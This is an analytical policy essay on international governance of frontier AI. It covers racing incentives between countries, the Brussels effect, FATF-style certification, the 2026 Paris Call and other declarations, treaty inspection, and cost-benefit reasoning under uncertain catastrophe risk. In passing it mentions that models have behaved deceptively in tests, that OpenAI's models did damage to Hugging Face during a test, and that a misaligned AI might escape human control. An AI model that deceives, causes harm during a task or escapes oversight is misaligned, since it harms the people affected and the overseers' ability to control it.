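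A higher risk of accidents changes the countries' incentives. If the risk triples, a country that races alone gains 10 points but expects to lose 12, for a total of −2, while the restrained country gets −22. If both race, each gets −18. A now prefers restraint if it expects B to show restraint, but still prefers to race if it expects B to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so a credible assurance could be enough to move the countries from racing to restraint. If the risk doubles again, restraint is the better choice whatever the other country does (−34 against −36 if the other races), and neither needs a promise.

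Observation can help even in the original game. Suppose the scores are yearly and the rivalry will matter for four years. If A cheats at the start, and B notices after six months and begins racing too, A gains 3 points and then loses 21. A comes out ahead by cheating early only if it can hide the cheating for more than two years. But a country might still cheat near the end, or gain a lead so large that retaliation comes too late.

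What countries observe about each other also matters. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled rival AI teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) and found that knowing more about one another's capabilities could increase the danger, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Governments are therefore safer showing each other that they are following the rules than revealing exactly how good their best models are.

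### What one large market can do alone

A government can avoid part of this problem by regulating what its residents buy. A developer that moved its headquarters to Dubai would still have to obey the EU AI Act to sell in Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies follow EU rules worldwide because a separate European product would cost more.

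Companies sometimes apply one jurisdiction's rules worldwide, but not always. Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C charging worldwide in 2023, although the EU law behind the change applied only in Europe. Terms of service are easier to vary by region than hardware, and companies have handled them differently. Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, to customers everywhere in 2018. That same year, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them beyond the GDPR.

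Frontier AI has some features of both. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the results of testing its hacking ability for the European market also apply to the copies used elsewhere. Better protection of the weights also benefits every customer. But filters work on each request separately, so a company can make them strict in Europe and loose elsewhere. The EU should therefore expect more influence abroad over testing and security than over what models refuse to do.

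Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta used its licence for Llama 3.2 to withhold the image-handling versions from people and companies based in the EU. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days, which suggests the market was too valuable to give up. There is little evidence yet on the act's own effect abroad, because enforcement is so recent.

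Small countries have much less to bargain with. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants frontier models to be sold only on the condition that they can be cut off in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could simply refuse, but refusing would be harder if fifty countries asked for the same condition.

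### Common tests, forms and audits

Governments can begin by sharing tests. An international network of national AI institutes was founded in November 2024, and its members have tested the same models together, partly to find out why different teams get different results. The United States and Britain were founding members, but China was not. Joint testing requires fewer staff and makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a bad result as one country's mistake. But it depends on members sharing methods that their security services may want to keep secret.

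Common reporting forms are less ambitious and probably easier. If a model breaks into computers in five countries, the developer may have to report it under five different definitions, and officials may not realise that the reports concern the same incident. In 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common format with 29 items. Countries could adopt it without agreeing on deadlines or penalties.

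Mutual recognition of audits requires more trust, because one government accepts an inspection that another supervised. The EU and the United States signed an agreement covering inspections of medicine factories in 1998, but it did not work properly until 2017. Each side first had to satisfy itself that the other's inspectors were good enough. AI audits have the further problem that they may check compliance with different rules. The AI Office could not tell from an Illinois compliance audit, for instance, whether the developer met European requirements.

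These arrangements help countries that already want to cooperate. They give an unwilling one no reason to join.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to give governments a reason to enforce safety rules. An international body would certify jurisdictions that had adequate rules and enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and would stop selling them specialised chips. A country that tried to attract developers by ignoring safety would therefore lose export markets and access to chips from certified countries.

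The closest working precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It isn't based on a treaty and can't fine anyone. Officials from other countries visit a country, compare its laws with FATF's 40 recommendations, and check whether those laws produce results such as prosecutions. A country that does badly usually gets about a year to improve. If it fails, FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees with it on a plan to fix the problems. A few countries, such as North Korea and Iran, are on a harsher blacklist.

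Banks impose most of the penalty for being on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. They check payments to and from a listed country more carefully, or stop handling them. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Pakistan was added to the list in 2018 and removed in 2022, after completing 34 required actions.

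The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gets countries to comply largely because no government has to start a trade dispute to punish those that don't. Banks act to protect themselves, a listed country's own businesses press for reform, and an action plan sets out what the country must do to get off the list. An AI version might work similarly if cloud companies, insurers and chip sellers treated a listed country as a bad risk.

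But countries can pass the laws FATF wants and do little with them. FATF has also been much gentler with powerful members. In 2016 its evaluators found that the United States did not comply with the recommendation on identifying companies' real owners, but FATF never put the country on the list. Banks could hardly have stopped dealing in dollars if it had. Certification for AI would have the same weakness, since the most important jurisdictions to certify are the United States and China. It would be much better at preventing havens than at restraining either country.

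### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. That institution would need most of the machinery of a treaty. Neither the United States nor China was an original signatory.

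The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, when French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. Six countries signed that day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

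Signatories to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold tests and risk assessments. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use could be valuable because most national rules are weakest there.

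Other promises are loosely worded. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the parties will explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. The declaration sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak. The wording also seems to have been unsettled, since the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it.

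By 10 November the Dutch government's list also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He also argued that agreeing to the call's principles should be a condition of market access. If the EU did that, Google and Meta would have a reason to sign. But the promises would need rewriting first, because officials can't exclude a company for breaking a promise that is too vague to interpret.

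At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His outline includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that can't carry out the rules alone. The next day, he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

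The UN can include countries that other talks leave out. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. But he leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public and be kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

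The G20 is a promising place for such a deal because the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, so Britain will be asking other countries to guarantee independent checks that it does not yet require itself. Waiting makes some sense because a British law would reach few frontier developers, but such a law could strengthen Britain's case by giving negotiators a working example.

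The United States and China have begun talking directly. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September on an alert system for serious AI incidents. Bessent said before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in mid-November, that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that officials had not said publicly who would staff the alert system or what would happen after an alert.

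Whether anyone answers an alert depends on those details. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A good alert channel could still limit the damage from an escaped model, or stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not show whether the other country was restraining its developers, which each government needs to know in the two-country game.

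### What would a treaty add?

A treaty could give inspectors a legal right to enter data centres, require governments to declare what is in them, and specify what happens after a breach. It would also be harder to drop after an election than a declaration, although most treaties let countries withdraw. But a treaty would take longer to start, because negotiators need to settle definitions that a declaration can leave vague, and the US Senate must approve it by a two-thirds majority.

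Nuclear inspection is the usual model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check the records, measure the material, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. Their goal for plutonium is to notice within about a month if a country diverts 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

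Inspectors failed to find Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because they visited mainly the sites that Iraq had declared. A new protocol in 1997 gave them wider access and let them take environmental samples in countries that accepted it. But detecting a breach does not always stop it. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declaration in 1992, but the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

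An AI inspectorate could similarly ask for a register of chips, compare it with manufacturers' sales, and check what the largest data centres were running. But the detection goal would be much harder to set. Inspectors who visited every 90 days would always catch a 100-day training run in progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year, so a year later the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 17 days, starting and finishing between visits. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring, which governments and companies would fear could be used to steal their secrets.

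Model weights, unlike uranium, can also be copied, so a country could give up every undeclared chip and still keep a hidden copy of a dangerous model on a disk. A treaty could therefore limit large new training runs far more reliably than it could make anyone delete an existing model.

Perhaps the biggest difference is political. The nuclear treaty lets five countries keep their weapons, and inspectors mainly visit the others, whereas an AI treaty would require inspections of the two leading countries. American–Soviet arms control is a better comparison. Under a 1987 treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors into military sites. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of a violation.

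Leaving the agreement was the main sanction available, and it would be for AI too. The UN Security Council can punish a treaty violator, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A treaty between them would therefore hold mostly because each would lose if the other resumed racing. Inspection would make that threat more credible by shortening the time a country could cheat unnoticed.

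### A step towards a treaty, or a substitute for one?

Supporters of informal agreements can cite the trade in hazardous chemicals as a precedent. In 1989 governments started a voluntary system for warning importing countries about dangerous pesticides and industrial chemicals. After learning how to run it, they turned it into a binding treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998. AI institutes could likewise work out how to test models and protect secrets before diplomats write those methods into law. A treaty drafted without that experience might require a useless test for years.

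Informal agreements can also give governments an excuse to stop short of binding ones. The UN endorsed voluntary principles on business and human rights in 2011. Talks on a binding treaty began in 2014 but had not produced one eleven years later, while opponents argued that the voluntary principles should come first. CeSIA has reason to worry about this, because in 2025 it helped organise a call for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The Paris Call came seven weeks before that deadline and contained no such limits.

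The details of an informal agreement probably matter more than its legal status. If the Paris signatories build the shared repository and agree on common tests, a future inspectorate can use both. If they only meet again and sign another declaration, the models will have improved for a year while governments made no practical progress.

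## How should uncertainty about the risk affect the choice?

Governments have to choose among these options without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts for the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The question covered every human cause, including laboratory accidents, and there is even less history on which to base forecasts about AI alone.

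### Resilience or restriction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base restrictions on such numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they point out that insurers can price car accidents because there are many past accidents to count, whereas for an AI catastrophe there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. They want policymakers to favour resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. For bioterrorism, this means restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

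They describe most of their resilience policies as "no regret", because these would help however AI develops. These policies include transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They oppose most licences and other attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave society exposed if that single barrier fails.

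*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, restates the case for resilience. It accepts that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but argues that this would gain a few months at most. It would demand stronger justification for a measure that acts on anticipated harm, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. It cites encryption software as a warning. The American government restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, then had to give up most of the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The paper also concedes that resilience needs many agencies to work together, which the federal government is bad at.

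Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about waiting. Available evidence is skewed because companies publish selectively and some harms are hard to measure. There is also no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation.

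Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, document risks and report incidents. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt these rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 such measures. By its count, the United States and Britain had each fully adopted only one of them by February 2025, which was to establish a government AI institute.

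A process rule can delay a model as much as a licence would, for example if a developer must finish a four-month outside risk assessment before launch.

Casper and colleagues aimed some of their criticism at a group of seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, that had written in 2024 that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They found the group's proposals too vague and objected that five of its members had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. By 2025 the two positions were much closer. Bommasani's group, which includes Narayanan, wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more and protect outside researchers, so that these policies would produce evidence for later ones. It also warned that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction.

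So all three camps support disclosure and incident reporting, but they disagree over licences and other restrictions. Both sides of that dispute can cite the Hugging Face breach. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected a badly behaved system to fail early tests before anyone trusted it with anything serious, but OpenAI's models did their damage during a test. However, Hugging Face's own defences caught and stopped the attack, which is how resilience should work.

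### A trial with two readings

The largest experiment on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology shows how one result can support opposite policies. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

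Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The result was surprising and reassuring, because Parry and colleagues' forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on biology tasks done at a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate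 as those with only the internet.

Why the novices failed also matters. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 29 of them used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

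If Rodriguez and colleagues are right, the trial partly measured the weakness of mid-2025 models, and a lack of manual skill may protect the public less than the trial suggested. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, which studies biological threats. Their view that newer models would help more is still a prediction, but repeating the trial with newer models could settle it.

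A repeat would be slow, though. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year alongside quicker tests, and accepts the gaps between trials only where a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which a company can't do once it has published the model's weights.

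### What a government would have to believe

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can supply a reliable probability of catastrophe, but a calculation can still show how high it would have to be for each option to make sense. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and let *p* be the chance of one over the next five years without rules. The $1 trillion and the other figures in the table are invented. The cost of the rules includes the delay to useful products, and the last three columns add the expected damage that the rules fail to prevent.

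| | Cost of the rules | Share of risk removed | Total if *p* = 0.1% | Total if *p* = 1% | Total if *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | $1 billion | 10% | **$1.9 billion** | $10 billion | $91 billion |
| Audits | $2 billion | 30% | $2.7 billion | **$9 billion** | $72 billion |
| Licensing | $12 billion | 50% | $12.5 billion | $17 billion | **$62 billion** |

For audits at 1%, for example, the total is $2 billion + 0.01 × 0.7 × $1 trillion = $9 billion.

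Moving from disclosure to audits costs another $1 billion and removes a further 20% of the risk. That reduction is worth *p* × $200 billion, so the move is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.5%. Moving from audits to licensing costs another $10 billion for the same reduction, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 5%.

These thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, they fall to 0.05% and 0.5%. If the licensing agency is understaffed and removes only 35% of the risk, licensing beats audits only when *p* is above 20%. A government with little enforcement capacity should therefore require much stronger evidence of danger before it chooses licensing, or build the agency first.

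Narayanan and Kapoor would object that even the direction of some effects is unknown. If licensing concentrated AI in a few companies and made a catastrophe more likely, it would be the wrong choice at any value of *p*. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of violating that principle. Both objections are serious for licensing but much weaker for audits. A government that refuses to estimate *p* still has to choose a policy. If it stays with disclosure, it is acting as though *p* were below 0.5%, or as though audits didn't work.

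### What is better information worth?

Some uncertainty will last, such as how likely a nuclear war is in the next decade. Other uncertainty may disappear with research. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They think uncertainty about catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system with the wrong goals escapes human control, is also of this second kind, because research might show that the true risk is zero.

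If so, the research could be very valuable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The average is about 1.1%, so the government chooses audits, at an expected total of $9.6 billion. If it could learn the true value of *p* first, it would choose disclosure in the safe case and licensing in the dangerous one, and the expected total would fall to $7.9 billion. Learning the value first is therefore worth about $1.7 billion, roughly 900 times the cost of the novice trial.

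No study is that good, but suppose one gives a warning 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. A reassuring result would lower the government's estimate of *p* to about 0.4%, and the government would switch from audits to disclosure. A warning would raise the estimate to about 3.1%, and the government would still choose audits. The study is worth about $200 million, all of it from the chance of a reassuring result.

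The novice trial seems to have had the opposite pattern. After learning its result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that AI users succeeded five times as often as the others. Their question was broader than the *p* in the table and covered a single year. But if a government treated their answers as *p*, it would have stayed with disclosure after the actual result and moved to audits after the fivefold one.

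The table understates the value of audits because it includes only the risk they remove. Auditors also learn things about developers that help the government choose its next rule. Casper and colleagues make this argument for process regulation, and it could justify audits even when *p* is somewhat below 0.5%.

### Rules that tighten when a trigger is met

People who disagree about *p* may still agree on what would change their minds, and a law can use that agreement. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) sets out the idea that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. A later paper by Karnofsky (2024) adds that the developer will delay deployment if necessary. For instance, a law could begin with disclosure and require audits once a repeat of the novice trial found a fivefold benefit. Someone who thinks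 that will never happen should expect the rule to impose almost no burden.

Someone has to decide when the trigger is met, and in November 2026 Anthropic decided for itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the relevant threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company meets when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already met it. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had.

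Anthropic and its critic disagreed for only a few days, but nobody could have overruled the company if it had said no. Outsiders could not easily have argued the point either, because Anthropic had redacted parts of METR's assessment.

The word "expects" is useful in a trigger because a rule that applies only after danger is observed may take effect too late. It also makes the trigger harder to enforce, since a company's expectations are mostly known only to its executives. A law could address this by requiring the developer to report when it expects to cross the threshold, while also letting an agency declare the threshold crossed on the basis of published tests. Either step would start the process, and the safeguards would stay in force during any appeal by the developer.

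People may also find reasons to dismiss a trigger once it is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, describes commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI systems behaved deceptively. Models have since behaved deceptively, and the industry did not pause. Perhaps that trigger was a bad one, since a model can deceive somebody in a test without being dangerous. But a company can revise its own trigger as soon as it becomes inconvenient, whereas a legislature would have to vote to change one set in law.

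Safeguards also take time to build, so a trigger for action needs an earlier trigger for preparation. The gap between the two depends on how fast the models improve.

### What does a delay cost?

Kinniment and colleagues measure progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a delay of *d* months it grows by a factor of

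2^(*d* / 3.6).

During an 18-month delay, like the one before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect, the horizon would double five times if the trend holds, making it 32 times as long. The successor to a model that can now do 27-hour tasks could then do 860-hour tasks, about five months of full-time work.

The same formula shows when to start preparing. If a safeguard takes six months to build, and a law requires it once models reach a horizon of 100 hours, developers need to start building it when the horizon is about 31 hours.

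A horizon 32 times as long doesn't make a model 32 times as dangerous, and the trend may not hold. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the same 18-month delay would bring only about a sixfold increase. Most of the measured tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which makes them easy to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* warns that tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Laboratory biology is even less like software work. But a legislature that allows 18 months for preparation should still assume that its rules will apply to much more capable models than its members had in mind.

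Hasty rules also have drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can fix categories too early, for example by labelling all uses of AI in insurance high-risk when some only involve reading scanned forms. The American compute threshold is an example of this problem in frontier AI, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it.

The invented table can help compare the two kinds of mistake. Suppose *p* is 10%, so the government wants licensing, and suppose the risk is spread evenly over the five years. The government can license immediately under a rushed law, or rely on audits for 18 months while it writes a good one.

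- If the rushed law removes 45% of the risk, it beats audits, and starting early saves $1.5 billion.
- If it removes only 35%, it does worse than audits, and starting early loses $1.5 billion, provided the government replaces the law after 18 months.
- If it removes only 35% and nobody can get it changed, the government ends up $12 billion worse off than if it had waited.

On these figures, being able to correct a law matters more than when it takes effect. *Radical Optionality* makes a related case for building up government institutions now, before anyone knows which powers they will need, because agencies take years to create and an unused one costs little compared with a catastrophe.

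### Expiry dates and emergency powers

An expiry date is the simplest way to make a legislature review a rule. A licensing law could lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. That would reassure people who fear a permanent expansion of state power, and it would force officials to show what the licences had achieved.

But a gridlocked Congress can also let a good law expire. In July 2023 the federal programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants against terrorists lapsed, although the House had voted overwhelmingly to renew it. Companies might also delay complying in the third year, hoping the law would expire. A safer design would replace an expired licensing rule with compulsory audits. Disclosure and incident reporting probably need no expiry date, since they cost little and supply the evidence for any renewal.

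Emergency powers make waiting less dangerous, because a government that can stop a particular model for two weeks has less need to license every model in advance. But Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of power most, since officials can use it to avoid ordinary lawmaking, and temporary measures tend to last. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979 that was still in force more than 45 years later.

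The June 2026 order against Anthropic suggests that the government can exercise such powers even without a statute designed for them. The Commerce Department improvised one from export law, with no published standard. A statute could do better by limiting each order to 14 days, requiring written reasons, and letting a court extend the order only if officials produced new evidence. Fourteen days is short enough that a mistaken order would cost a developer some sales without putting it out of business, and long enough for a competent team to retest the model.
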